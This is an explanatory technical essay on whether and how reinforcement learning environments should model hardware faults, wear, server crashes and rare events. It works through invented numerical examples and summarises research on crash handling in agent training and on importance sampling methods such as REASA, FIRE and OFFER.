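
The model leaves out gradual wear. Reliability depends only on the current state and action, so wheels that have covered a thousand kilometres are as dependable as new ones unless the designer adds a record of past use to the state. Recording ten levels of wear plus "broken" for each of ten actuators multiplies the number of states by about 26 billion, instead of 1,024.

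#### Saving the wheels for the bridge

In the wheels-and-tracks example described earlier, the robot can also avoid the bridge by taking a longer route through sand and grass. Baldes and colleagues illustrate a run of the policy that ignores failure, in which the wheels fail just before the bridge and the robot has to return to its starting point and take the longer route. The failure-aware policy saves the wheels for the bridge but still uses them for speed near the goal, where the tracks can finish the trip if the wheels break.

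Replanning after the breakdown would not have prevented the detour, because by then the robot had used up the wheels. Baldes and colleagues call such planning "panglossian", after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, because each new plan assumes that nothing else will break.

A smaller version with invented numbers shows how likely the failure must be before it matters. Ten steps lead to the bridge. A step costs 1 on wheels and 2 on tracks, the tracks never fail, and there is no discounting. On each step the wheels fail with probability q if the robot uses them. If they fail before the bridge, the robot pays 2,000 for the detour and covers the remaining steps of the approach on tracks. Let J(n) be the lowest expected cost with n steps to go and working wheels. The two options cost

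wheels: 1 + (1 − q)J(n − 1) + q[2,000 + 2(n − 1)]

tracks: 2 + J(n − 1).

On the last step before the bridge, J(0) = 0, so the choice is between 1 + 2,000q for wheels and 2 for tracks. Tracks are better if q is greater than 1 in 2,000. Working backwards gives the same threshold for the other nine steps, so the best plan uses either wheels or tracks for the whole approach.

| Chance of losing the wheels, per step | Expected cost on wheels | Cost on tracks |
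|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 201.7 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30.0 | 20 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12.0 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 20 |

Planning with a nominal model always selects the wheels. When q is 1 in 10,000, the model underestimates the cost by a sixth, but the wheels are still the right choice. At 1 in 1,000, choosing the wheels leads to a cost 50% higher than choosing the tracks. The fleet of 96 robots described earlier had about one local fault per robot every 35 hours. If a step took one minute and every such fault disabled the wheels, q would be 1 in 2,100, which is close enough to the threshold that the two plans would have nearly the same cost.

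The threshold failure probability is the saving per step divided by the loss. If the loss from the detour were 2 million instead of 2,000, the robot should save its wheels at any failure probability above 1 in 2 million.

#### Tools that last longer

Robot experiments confirm that ignoring wear can lead to a needlessly destructive policy. Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, trained a robot arm to push a heavy object or open a door with a tool that was weaker in some places than in others. After each simulated attempt, their program calculated the stress in every small element of the tool. It then applied Miner's rule, which estimates damage as

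D = Σ n/N,

where n is the number of load cycles at a given stress and N is the number of such cycles that would break the material. An element with D = 1 has reached the end of its life. The most damaged element determined the tool's remaining life, and a policy that completed the task received a higher reward for a longer one.

In simulation, four tools in the pushing task lasted 1.33 to 8.01 times as long under policies trained with this reward as under a policy trained on the task alone, and the object ended about equally close to its target. Wu and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm until the tools broke, with three trials for each combination.

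| Task and tool | Uses before failure, task reward only | Uses before failure, with reward for tool life |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | more than 900 |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | more than 1,900 |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 |

The team cut notches into the tools to make them break sooner, so the ratios are more informative than the counts. Policies trained on the task alone often pushed with a weak part of the tool because it was convenient. Rewarding low torque was a poor substitute for rewarding tool life, since a gentle push in the wrong place can still concentrate stress.

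Tools never break in this training environment. Instead, the reward accounts for wear, so the policy gets a signal after every successful attempt rather than only when a tool breaks after hundreds of uses. However, Wu and colleagues scale the reward to the range of lifetimes in recent successful attempts, not to the price of a new tool. The policy learns to make tools last, but the training does not determine how much time or effort a longer life is worth. The method also trains a single fixed policy that does not respond to the tool's condition during use.

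### How much can an omitted fault matter?

Designers who do not want to work out every case can use the simulation lemma, a general bound on how far a policy's value in a model can be from its value in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, attribute the original version to Kearns and Singh in 2002.

Let p be the nominal transition probabilities for a fixed policy. In reality an omitted event happens with probability ε at each step and sends the machine to a state drawn from some other distribution f, so the true probabilities are

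p̃ = (1 − ε)p + εf.

Let V be the policy's value in the nominal model, extended to cover any states that the event can lead to, and let W be its true value. Rewards for each state and action are the same in both. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

W(s) − V(s) = γ Σ p̃(s′ | s)[W(s′) − V(s′)] + γε[average of V under f − average of V under p].

The first term is the error carried over from later steps, and the second is the new error from this step. Two averages of V cannot differ by more than the range of V, its highest value minus its lowest. If D is the largest error in any state, then D ≤ γD + γε × range, and therefore

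D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) × range.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves its version in much the same way, multiplying half the range by the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. That sum is at most 2ε here, so the result is the same. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses the highest possible value instead of the range in its version.

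For an event with a probability of one in a billion per step and γ = 0.99, the factor γε/(1 − γ) is about 0.0000001. If every reward is between 0 and 1, values range from 0 to 100, and leaving the event out changes the value of any policy by at most 0.00001. The best policy from the nominal model may differ from the true best policy, but Lobel and Parr show that it loses at most twice that bound, or 0.00002 out of a possible 100, which is too little to justify modelling the event.

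The bound becomes loose when ε is large compared with 1 − γ. For the 20-year process with hourly steps, an event with a probability of one in 100,000 gives a bound of about five times the range, which is useless, since an error cannot exceed the range. The derivation adds up new errors as if the event could keep striking a machine that it has already disabled. Lobel and Parr correct this and obtain, for rewards between 0 and 1 and an error only in the transitions,

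D ≤ γε/(1 − γ + γε) × 1/(1 − γ).

In the same example, this is about 83% of the highest possible value. They also show that no smaller bound is possible, using the example of a machine that earns 1 at every step until the omitted event sends it to a state where it earns nothing forever. This is the permanent breakdown from the beginning of the section, which Lobel and Parr also interpret as a change in the discount factor. A fault can therefore have the largest possible effect on a policy's value without changing which policy is best, if it affects every policy equally.

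The bound also gives little reassurance about rare catastrophes, because the range includes the loss from the event. Suppose the one-in-a-billion event destroys something worth a trillion, on the scale where a good step earns 1. The range is then about a trillion, and with γ = 0.99 the bound is about 99,000, nearly a thousand times what the machine could earn in its whole life. That figure is realistic, since an event with that probability at every step would have an expected loss of about 99,000. Even if a precaution prevented most of the damage and gave up little reward, the best policy under the nominal model would leave it out.

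A rare significant event has a small probability but a large effect on the expected return. Recognising one requires estimating both its probability and the loss it would cause, and a tenfold error in either changes the expected loss tenfold. Some designers replace the expected return with a worst-case objective for faults whose probability nobody can estimate accurately enough.

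## Why are these events usually left out?

Most designers of training environments leave out hardware faults, even for machines that are bound to have some. Rare faults produce too little data to learn from, their rates may be unknown, and modelling them takes effort and somewhat reduces everyday performance. Many designers also regard faults as the hardware engineers' job. These reasons are convincing for a radiation error in a protected chip but weak for a robot that has a fault every day or two.

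### Too little data

The Half-Cheetah policy on the Edge TPU had 114 silent corruptions per billion hours. A training run that simulates 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years of running, can expect

100,000 × 114 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.01

of them. About 99 runs in 100 would contain none, and the learner would end up with the same policy as if the fault were not in the model. Collecting 100 examples would take almost 900 million simulated hours.

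The one run in 100 that does include a corruption may learn the wrong lesson from it. Many methods for training language models make a group of attempts at the same task and compare them. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), each attempt has an advantage, which determines how strongly the update encourages it: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt has the same reward, all advantages are zero and the group teaches nothing. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculate that when each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of n contains both successes and failures with probability

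1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

They are concerned with hard tasks that seldom succeed, but the formula is symmetrical, so it also applies to an easy task that fails only when a rare fault occurs. If the fault ruins one attempt in a million, only about one in 31,000 groups of 32 attempts contains a ruined attempt. That attempt then has an advantage of −√31, or about −5.6, while each of the others has about +0.18. The update strongly discourages whatever the policy did in the ruined attempt, even if its actions had nothing to do with the fault.

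This argument assumes that faults occur in the simulator as rarely as they do in reality. A designer can make a fault occur in every tenth episode and correct for the higher rate afterwards. The argument also does not apply to frequent faults. At the 96-robot fleet's rate of one fault per robot every 35 hours, 100,000 simulated hours would contain about 2,900 faults.

### Unknown rates and larger models

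A measured fault rate applies only to one device doing one job. Bodmann and colleagues found that one policy had five times the error rate of another on the same chip. A new robot may have no failure record at all. Leaving a fault out assigns it a probability of zero, which is certainly wrong, but designers may feel that leaving it out is more rigorous than inventing a probability.

A rough estimate of a fault's probability is often enough to decide whether to model it. In the example with the wheels and tracks, the best plan changed when the chance of losing the wheels reached 1 in 2,000 per step. A designer can ignore the fault if they are confident that the true chance is below 1 in 10,000, and should include it if they are confident that it is above 1 in 500. The estimate is too rough only if its range includes 1 in 2,000.

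Another objection is that each actuator that can fail doubles the number of states. This matters less for a neural network, which learns from sampled episodes and doesn't need a list of states. The simulator can disable one part at the start of each episode. Training still takes longer because the policy must learn to handle more situations.

### Everyday performance and clean benchmarks

No policy can beat the best policy for the nominal model while the hardware works, so preparing for faults can only lower performance on days when nothing breaks. In the wheels-and-tracks example, a trip costs 20 on tracks and 10 on wheels that don't break. A customer who judges the robot on ordinary days will notice the difference.

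Whether the precaution is worthwhile depends on the fault rate. If a designer raised the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 to get more examples and forgot to correct for it, the policy would choose the tracks, even though the wheels would cost only 12 on average at the true rate. The exaggerated rate would cause the poor everyday performance, and including the fault at its true rate would have done no harm.

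Benchmarks reinforce the habit of leaving these events out. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes a testbed in which researchers can switch on separate difficulties, such as delayed rewards, irrelevant features and transition noise. Each stays off unless the user configures it. The closest to a fault is transition noise, which sends the agent to a random incorrect state with a chosen probability. This would be a poor model of a dead motor, because that failure persists from one step to the next.

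Clean defaults make sense for debugging an algorithm because they let a researcher study one difficulty at a time. Rajan and colleagues also point out that the right setting depends on the field. Someone who only wants high scores in a video game may not want any noise, while in robotics, adding noise to a deterministic simulator could be crucial. Their software includes wrappers that add some of the difficulties to Atari games and simulated robots, and Robust Gymnasium, described earlier, offers many more disturbances. Adding faults to a benchmark is therefore technically easy, but getting researchers to agree on which faults to add and how often is harder, and without agreement their results are difficult to compare.

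### Leaving faults to the engineers

A better argument for omission is that engineers can deal with faults separately from the policy. They can fit error-correcting memory, duplicate computers and watchdogs, test these protections on their own, and keep them for any policy that later runs on the machine. If the protections make a fault rare enough, and the loss it still causes is not enormous, the simulation lemma guarantees that leaving it out of the environment reduces the policy's performance very little.

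Developers of language-model agents, which use tools such as a search engine or a terminal to carry out tasks in many steps, often divide the work this way. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an isolated environment for the agent's tools, called a sandbox, whose deterministic interface prevents tool errors from spoiling what the agent learns. *DeepTravel* (2025) compares training a travel-planning agent on real online services with training it in a sandbox of about a million stored responses. The agent's reward did not clearly improve with the real services, and the team concluded that training needs a stable sandbox.

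Protection doesn't remove every effect of a fault, however. A watchdog that shuts down an overheating motor prevents a fire, but the policy must then control a robot with one fewer working motor. Protection during training can also hide problems that the policy will face later. Auriel W's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* describes harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) that silently return a default value when a call times out. The model learns that the call always succeeds instantly, and never learns to retry.

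The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a project that both removed faults and added them. When the KwaiKAT team audited early training episodes for its coding model, about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Overfull disks caused timeouts that invalidated 6–7% of episodes, and wrong system settings corrupted the automatic grading of another 6–7% of samples. In the worst cases, one misalignment left the model with empty observations for about 40 steps. The team had first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. Repairing the sandbox cut the error rate below 2% and made training collapses about ten times rarer.

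The same team deliberately adds missing dependencies, temporary command failures, truncated outputs and noisy logs, so that the model learns to keep investigating when something goes wrong. These differ from the accidental faults the team repaired, many of which changed the grade, so the model could lose reward for correct work. With the deliberate faults, grading still depends on the outcome of structured tests, and a model that works around the problem earns its reward.

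### When the training computers crash

Training software has to handle faults in the computers it runs on, but these faults are not part of the environment model. RLlib, a widely used reinforcement learning library, runs copies of the environment in many worker processes. Ray's *Fault tolerance and elastic training* describes RLlib's three levels of recovery. If a whole worker fails, for example because a cloud provider takes back the machine, RLlib can continue more slowly with the remaining workers. It tries to restart the lost worker and gives it the latest state before it collects new episodes. If only one environment fails, RLlib can restart it without rebuilding the worker. If an entire training run fails, the companion program Ray Tune can restart it from the last checkpoint.

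Restarting a single environment makes its worker wait. Ray therefore suggests running one environment per worker for on-policy algorithms, which learn only from episodes that the current policy has produced. Recovery then happens at the worker level, so the other workers can carry on. If no healthy workers remain, RLlib waits for a set number of iterations before it stops the job.

These settings keep the job running, but the designers still have to decide what the learner should do with an episode that broke halfway. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes the training framework for a family of open language models, explicitly leaves this "failure policy" to the user.

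Developers of language-model agents usually exclude episodes in which the environment failed. The training system for *GLM-5* (2026) records why each attempt failed and removes those in which the environment collapsed. If more than half of a group of attempts remains, the system repeats valid attempts until the group is full. Otherwise, it drops the group. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same rule. *MintAct* (2026), which describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces, reports masking the affected attempts so that they count in neither the group's statistics nor the update.

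*Maco-RL* (2026) compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others in its group, so one crash can affect how the rest are scored. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1, three fail with 0, and one crashes. If the crash counts as 0, the other seven attempts average 3/7 for each success, and its advantage is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. If the crash is left out, the average is 3/6 and the advantage is 0.5. Counting a server failure as 0 would therefore make the successful attempts look better than they were, and the update would also discourage whatever the model did before the crash.

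Excluding the entire attempt wastes the work done before the fault. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026), on a search agent that handles images and text, describes a training objective that ignores the steps after a fatal tool error and protects the useful reasoning before it. Resuming the attempt would save even more, but *Belayer* (2026) points out that an agent's commands change files and running programs, so the system must restore those along with the conversation. Retrying is simpler when only a server has failed. In the GLM-5 system, each server sends a regular signal, and the system removes unhealthy servers and sends retries to healthy ones.

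### Dropping a crash is a modelling choice

Suppose an agent can complete a task in two ways. Action A earns a reward of 1 but crashes 30% of the time, and action B always earns 0.8. How crashes are handled determines which action the agent learns.

| Treatment of a crash | Average for A | Average for B | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the episode | 1 | 0.8 | A |
| Retry until an episode finishes | 1 | 0.8 | A |
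| Score it 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | B |
| Score it −0.2 | 0.64 | 0.8 | B |

When designers drop crashed episodes, they average the reward over only the episodes that finish, which gives what the agent would earn if crashes were impossible. They are then training in the nominal model, which assumes no crashes, even though the real environment crashes and they never wrote that assumption down. Retrying crashed episodes has the same effect but takes more computing time.

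The crash should count if it would also happen in deployment. For example, A might load a file too large for many users' computers. Users would then get nothing 30% of the time, so a score of zero is right and B is the better action. A negative score would be right if a crash also did damage, such as deleting the user's work.

If the crash happens only because of how the training cluster is set up, the episode should be dropped. For example, A might run a long series of tests that overloads a disk shared by thousands of training episodes, while the deployed agent has a disk to itself. A's correct reward is then 1, and scoring crashes as zero would teach the agent to avoid thorough testing.

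The choice does not always matter. With these rewards, both treatments favour A as long as its crash rate is below 20%. If the cluster crashed 30% of all episodes regardless of the action, scoring crashes as zero would lower the averages to 0.7 and 0.56, which would add noise but keep A ahead. In an intermediate case, the deployed system restarts after each crash and tries again. A then causes about 0.43 crashes per completed task, so it remains the better action if each crash reduces the reward by less than about 0.47.

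Dropping crashed attempts gives the model less practice on tasks that crash more often. Suppose half of all attempts at a large programming task overload the sandbox. Under the rule used for GLM-5 and Solar Open 2, a group of eight attempts needs at least five valid ones to be kept, which would happen only 36% of the time. The model would then get much less practice on large tasks than the designers intended, even if the cluster caused every crash.

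### Deciding what caused the crash

The right treatment depends on the cause, which can be hard to determine. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) gives examples of two causes with the same symptom. A full disk on a managed machine is an external problem, unless the agent filled it with its own log files.

Pu and colleagues use this distinction in training. An attempt scores zero if the agent writes an infinite loop or uses up its own memory. If the server classifies the fault as its own, for instance because another episode used up the memory, the system removes the attempt before calculating the group's average. They acknowledge that the server can misclassify faults. The agent then looks better than it is if a crash it caused is removed, or worse if it gets a zero for a server fault.

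This system also repairs workers and isolates episodes from one another. Before Pu and colleagues introduced it, similar training runs levelled off near 47 out of 100 on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in phone-style apps. Comparable runs later reached 73 to 74. The improvement cannot be credited to the exclusion rule alone, because the repairs also saved episodes that would have been lost. Pu and colleagues did not record how many attempts the system excluded or test what would have happened if those attempts had scored zero.

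Timeouts are especially ambiguous because either a slow server or a confused agent can cause them. *Maco-RL* gives zero reward to office tasks that exceed their time or step limit, since these tasks are usually short and an overrun often means that the agent is repeating itself. For programming tasks, it tests the unfinished work and gives 80% of the reward it would otherwise earn. Evaluators also have to decide how to treat timeouts. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the Terminal-Bench test of command-line skills, filtered out infrastructure errors, which made up about 27% of the original trials. It kept the timeouts and graded whatever work the agent had left, and 11.8% of those trials passed.

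*MANGO Arena* (2026) shows that a careless default can mislead. Language models ran companies in a simulated supply chain, and whenever a call failed, the company ordered nothing and the log recorded a rule violation. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, as did eight calls to a model named Luna. Luna's failures came from a limit on requests per minute and stopped once the software kept within it. Seven DeepSeek calls still failed in the second round because the model used its entire allowance of 12,000 tokens (pieces of text) on hidden reasoning and wrote no answer. A deployed model could fail in the same way, so these failures should count towards its score.

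Some external faults could also occur in deployment. In tests for *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), the simulator's vision service went offline, the agent reported this, and the grader marked the episode as a failure. The team now reruns every episode with such an error, whatever the outcome. This is fair when comparing agents, but a real robot can also lose its camera, and reporting the loss would then be a good response. If training discards all such episodes, the agent is never rewarded for reporting the fault.

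### Cut off or finished?

Algorithms that learn a value function have another option. They can keep the steps before a crash and estimate the reward that would have followed. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments, separates two ways for an episode to end. Termination means that the task has reached a final state, such as a robot lying broken on the floor, after which there is no more reward. Truncation means that something outside the task, usually a time limit, stopped the episode early. For a last step with reward r that leads to state s′, the learner should move its value estimate towards

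r after a termination,

r + γV(s′) after a truncation.

Bootstrapping means using the estimate V(s′) in place of rewards the learner has not observed. Gymnasium defines truncation by time, but the same reasoning applies to a crashed server, since the robot could have continued.

With the numbers used earlier, suppose the can robot finds two cans and still has a high charge when the simulator crashes. V(high) is about 16.95, so the correct target is 2 + 0.9 × 16.95, or about 17.3. Treating the crash as a termination gives a target of 2, as if the robot would never collect another can.

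Frequent cluster crashes change what the policy learns if the learner treats each crash as final. If the cluster crashes with probability c at each step, the learner learns values for a discount factor of γ(1 − c), just as it would if the robot itself broke down at that rate. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1%, the discount factor falls to about 0.98, and the effective planning horizon is roughly 50 steps instead of 100.

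*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls the equivalent treatment of time limits "a common mistake" and proposes bootstrapping from the last state. In the *Learning to Locomote* (2020) experiments, doing so improved results significantly, particularly for the simulated Ant and Half-Cheetah, whose episodes often run until the time limit. *rl-triton* (2026) explains that to use the right state, the program must supply the interrupted episode's value separately, because the next state in the learner's memory belongs to the following episode.

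Bootstrapping is wrong for a failure that would also end the job in deployment, even if a computer caused it. If the robot's own processor fails permanently, a target of 17.3 counts cans that the robot will never collect, and training doesn't teach the policy to avoid or prepare for the failure. Group-based methods such as GRPO have no learned value function to bootstrap from, which helps explain why language-model developers usually drop interrupted attempts instead.

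Even for a simulator crash, the estimate of future reward is only as accurate as the learner's knowledge of the last state. Some physics simulators crash because the robot has moved into an extreme position that they cannot simulate. If every episode that reaches this position ends there, the learner never observes what follows, so it cannot correct an estimate that is too high.

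## How can a policy learn from events too rare to appear in training?

If a designer makes a one-in-a-million fault occur in every tenth simulated episode, even a short training run contains thousands of examples. Without a correction, the learner would overestimate the risk by a factor of 100,000. Importance sampling, the standard correction, divides the weight of each simulated fault by that same factor.

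### Weighting the samples

Let p(x) be the true probability of an outcome x, such as a particular episode, and let h(x) be the quantity to average, such as the loss. A simulator that produces outcomes with different probabilities q(x) still gives the right average if the learner multiplies each h(x) by p(x)/q(x), because

Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The simulator must be able to produce every outcome that can happen in reality, because reweighting samples cannot correct for an outcome that never appears in them.

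Suppose a fault occurs in one in a million episodes and causes a loss of 1,000,000, so the expected loss is 1 per episode. In 10,000 episodes at the true rate, there is a 99% chance that no fault occurs and the estimated loss is zero. A single fault would raise the estimate to 100. If the simulator instead introduces the fault with a probability of 0.1 in each episode, the same number of episodes contains about 1,000 faults. Each has a weight of 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001 and counts as a loss of 10, so the estimate is about 1 per episode, with a standard error of 0.03. Reaching this accuracy at the true rate would take about 1.1 billion episodes.

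*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) uses the same ratio to predict how a policy will perform outside the simulator, with the real world as p and the simulator as q. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, to estimate the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion.

### Normal steps and rare events

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, applied importance sampling to rare events in an MDP. In their model, the next state comes from the normal dynamics f with probability 1 − ε and from the rare-event dynamics g with probability ε:

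p(s′ | s, a) = ε(s) g(s′ | s) + [1 − ε(s)] f(s′ | s, a).

The distribution of normal transitions, f, depends on the agent's action a. The distribution of rare transitions, g, and their probability, ε, do not, because a rare event happens regardless of what the agent does, like a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. Normal steps and rare events lead to separate sets of states. Frank and colleagues count only events that have a large effect on the policy's value.

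The simulator leaves f and g alone and replaces ε with a different rate, ε̂:

q(s′ | s, a) = ε̂(s) g(s′ | s) + [1 − ε̂(s)] f(s′ | s, a).

If s′ is a rare-event state, f(s′ | s, a) is zero, and the weight is

p/q = ε(s)g(s′ | s) / [ε̂(s)g(s′ | s)] = ε(s)/ε̂(s).

If s′ is a normal state, g(s′ | s) is zero, and the same division gives (1 − ε(s))/(1 − ε̂(s)). With ε = 0.001 and ε̂ = 0.5, for instance, the weights are 0.002 and 1.998. Since f and g cancel, the designer does not need to know them, and the method works with simulators that are too complex to write out as a table of probabilities. (The paper's formula for the weights checks the current state instead of the next one, which must be a slip. The algorithm in Frank (2009), *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, a master's thesis with the same title, checks the next state.)

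In this model, a fault ends at the next normal step because normal dynamics never lead to a rare-event state. This suits a temporary fault, such as a network link that recovers after half a day. Modelling a permanent motor failure requires a small change. The broken machine gets its own normal dynamics, and the simulator exaggerates only the probability that a working motor breaks. After the breakdown, the simulator follows the true probabilities and every weight is 1.

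### How often to simulate the event

Frank and colleagues evaluate a given policy with temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves the estimate V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′) after every step. Their algorithm, REASA, also adjusts the simulated rate as it learns. It starts with ε̂ = 1/2 in every state and then repeats six steps:

1. Draw an action from the policy.
2. Trigger a rare event with probability ε̂(s). Draw the next state s′ from g if the event occurs and from f if it does not, and record the reward r.
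3. Set the weight w to ε(s)/ε̂(s) after a rare event and to (1 − ε(s))/(1 − ε̂(s)) after a normal step.
4. Calculate the error w[r + γV(s′)] − V(s) and add a fraction of it to V(s). States visited shortly before also receive part of this correction.
5. After a rare event, move a running average T(s) towards ε(s)[r + γV(s′)]. After a normal step, move another running average, U(s), towards (1 − ε(s))[r + γV(s′)].
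6. Set ε̂(s) to |T(s)| / (|T(s)| + |U(s)|), but keep it between a small number δ and 1 − δ.

T(s) is the part of the state's value that comes from rare events, and U(s) is the part from normal steps. If ε is 0.001 and the return is −100,000 after a rare event and 100 after a normal step, then T(s) is −100 and U(s) is 99.9, so the simulator triggers the event in about half of all steps. If ε were one in a million, T(s) would be −0.1 and the simulated rate would be about 0.1%, still 1,000 times the true rate.

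This rule follows from a general result about importance sampling, which is that the estimate varies least when the simulator produces each outcome in proportion to p(x)|h(x)|, its true probability times the size of its effect. REASA can only approximate this because it controls one number per state, not the probability of every transition. The limit δ keeps both kinds of step in the simulation and stops the weights from growing without bound. Frank suggests setting δ to a tenth of the smallest true event probability. Under standard conditions, the estimates converge to the policy's true values if the program stores them in a table. If it calculates them as a weighted sum of features, they converge to the same estimates as ordinary TD learning, which are generally approximations.

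### Random MDPs and a ten-city network

The first experiment used small random MDPs with ten normal states and one rare-event state, which the agent entered with probability 0.001 per step. An ordinary step gave a reward of about 1, and the rare event gave about 10,000. The rare event carried a reward rather than a penalty because ASA, one of the algorithms compared, required positive rewards. Frank and colleagues gave ordinary TD learning 2,300 steps for every step of REASA, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event. REASA still had a smaller average error over 70 runs. It did about as well as ASA, which must know and be able to change every transition probability.

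In the second experiment, which was closer to a hardware problem, an agent ran a telecommunications network between ten North American cities. The network had nine links and no spare routes, so any broken link cut off some of the traffic. Each link failed about once in 1,460 days and stayed down for about 12 hours. Delivered traffic earned $1,000 a day per unit and mile, while undelivered traffic cost $200,000 an hour. An average failure therefore cost as much as the affected traffic earned in 2,400 days. The fixed policy never built new links, but added capacity to any link that was 90% full.

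REASA converged to a daily probability of 0.155 that at least one link fails, or about one failure per link every 54 days. Its value estimate converged within the first 2,000 episodes, each covering ten simulated years. Ordinary TD learning eventually reached the same value, but its estimates fluctuated much more along the way. Fast convergence was useful because the simulator had to recalculate the routes of all traffic for every simulated day.

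The paper gives the true daily probability of a failure among the nine links as 0.00896, but this does not follow from its own failure rate. One failure per link in 1,460 days gives

1 − (1 − 1/1,460)⁹ ≈ 0.0061.

The printed figure would be correct for one failure in 1,000 days. If the program used 0.00896 in its weights while the links failed once in 1,460 days, it would have overstated the losses from failures by about 46%. Since both algorithms reached the same value, the program probably used one rate throughout and the mistake is only in the description.

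At the stated rate, a ten-year episode contains about 22 days with a failure. Ordinary learning therefore had examples of failures in every episode, and it struggled because such expensive events cause noise. The experiment does not test faults so rare that most training runs would never include one.

### From judging a policy to improving it

REASA has four main limits. It evaluates a fixed policy without improving it, needs the true ε, needs a simulator with an adjustable event rate, and assumes that events do not depend on the agent's actions. The last limit is the easiest to relax. If wheels break more often than tracks, for example, the designer can use a separate ε for each action, and f and g still cancel in the weights. But the designer then has to know the failure rate of every action.

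Frank tried to remove the first limit by combining REASA with SARSA, a standard algorithm that improves the policy while estimating its value. The agent had to build the ten-city network from nothing. The combination learned no faster than SARSA alone, and its results varied only slightly less. The agent first built far too many links and then removed some of them. While the network had plenty of spare routes, a broken link did no harm, so the agent learned nothing useful from simulating more failures. Whether an event is significant depends on the policy, and for most of its training this agent followed policies that already coped with failures.

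*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) had more success with a different problem, managing applications on edge servers that can fail. Edge servers are small computers near users, for example at mobile phone masts. As a user moves, the operator has to decide which server should run the user's application and whether to store a backup on another. Storing and moving a backup incurs a small penalty in every time slot, while a server failure without a usable backup incurs a large one.

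FIRE uses Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves Q(s, a) towards

w[r + γ max Q(s′, b)],

where the maximum runs over the next actions b and w is the same weight as in REASA. Siew and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to those of the best policy for the true failure rate. The central step of the proof is short. The simulated probability of each transition times its weight equals the true probability, so on average the update solves the Bellman equation of the real system. This remains true while ε̂ changes during training.

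The team tested the method with three and nine servers and a failure probability of 0.01 per time slot. With nine servers, one version of FIRE learned a value of about −15 for keeping a backup on a different server, −75 for no backup, and −81 for a backup on the same server as the application. FIRE's average cost was lower than that of ordinary Q-learning at the true failure rate. In the test that allowed backups at any server, FIRE's cost was higher while the servers worked and much lower when one failed.

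Siew and colleagues overstate their case when they say that ordinary Q-learning cannot find the best policy in this setting. At a failure rate of 0.01, it encounters a failure about every 100 steps, and it converges to the best policy if it trains for long enough. The paper reports that the ordinary learners ended up with nearly random policies that kept moving the application for no reason, which suggests that they had not finished learning. The results show that importance sampling reaches a good policy sooner. FIRE also shares REASA's other three limitations.

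### Finding out which events matter

Many robot controllers learn with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy in the direction that seems to increase the return. Rare events make that direction hard to estimate. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that if only an event of probability ε can produce reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update from one episode is at most √ε. The same bound applies to the part of an update that comes from faults. For a one-in-a-million fault, the bound is 0.001, so the update must be averaged over at least about a million episodes for the signal to match the noise.

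*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) searches for a good rate at which to simulate rare events. A designer may know that a helicopter is unstable in a tornado without knowing whether tornadoes matter for choosing between policies, or which simulator settings produce one. OFFER alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy, weighting each episode by its true probability divided by its simulated probability. The second changes the simulator's settings to reduce the variance of the first. Events that strongly affect the policy update then become more frequent in simulation, even if nobody listed them beforehand. OFFER still needs the true probabilities of the settings to calculate the weights.

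One test used mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In one episode out of 100, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. Ordinary training improved performance only in normal episodes, and overall performance hardly changed. OFFER learned to simulate the shifted landscape in about 80% of episodes, or 90% when the policy could not tell which landscape it was in. These figures are close to the rare episodes' share of the expected penalty, which is 10/(10 + 0.99), or about 91%, if both kinds of episode last equally long. In a harder version, the rare event required two separate triggers to coincide, and OFFER learned to raise the probability of both.

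In the basic version of this task, the simulator decides once per episode whether the event occurs. If a fault can strike at any step, the weights for each step multiply and can become extreme. Suppose a fault has a true probability of 0.1% per step and the simulator raises it to 10%. About 90% of 100-step episodes should have no fault, but only about one in 38,000 simulated episodes has none, and it receives a weight of about 34,000. For a permanent fault that does not depend on the actions, the designer can avoid this by first giving the episode a 50% chance of containing a fault, then drawing the time of any fault from its true distribution. The weights are then 0.19 with a fault and 1.81 without one.

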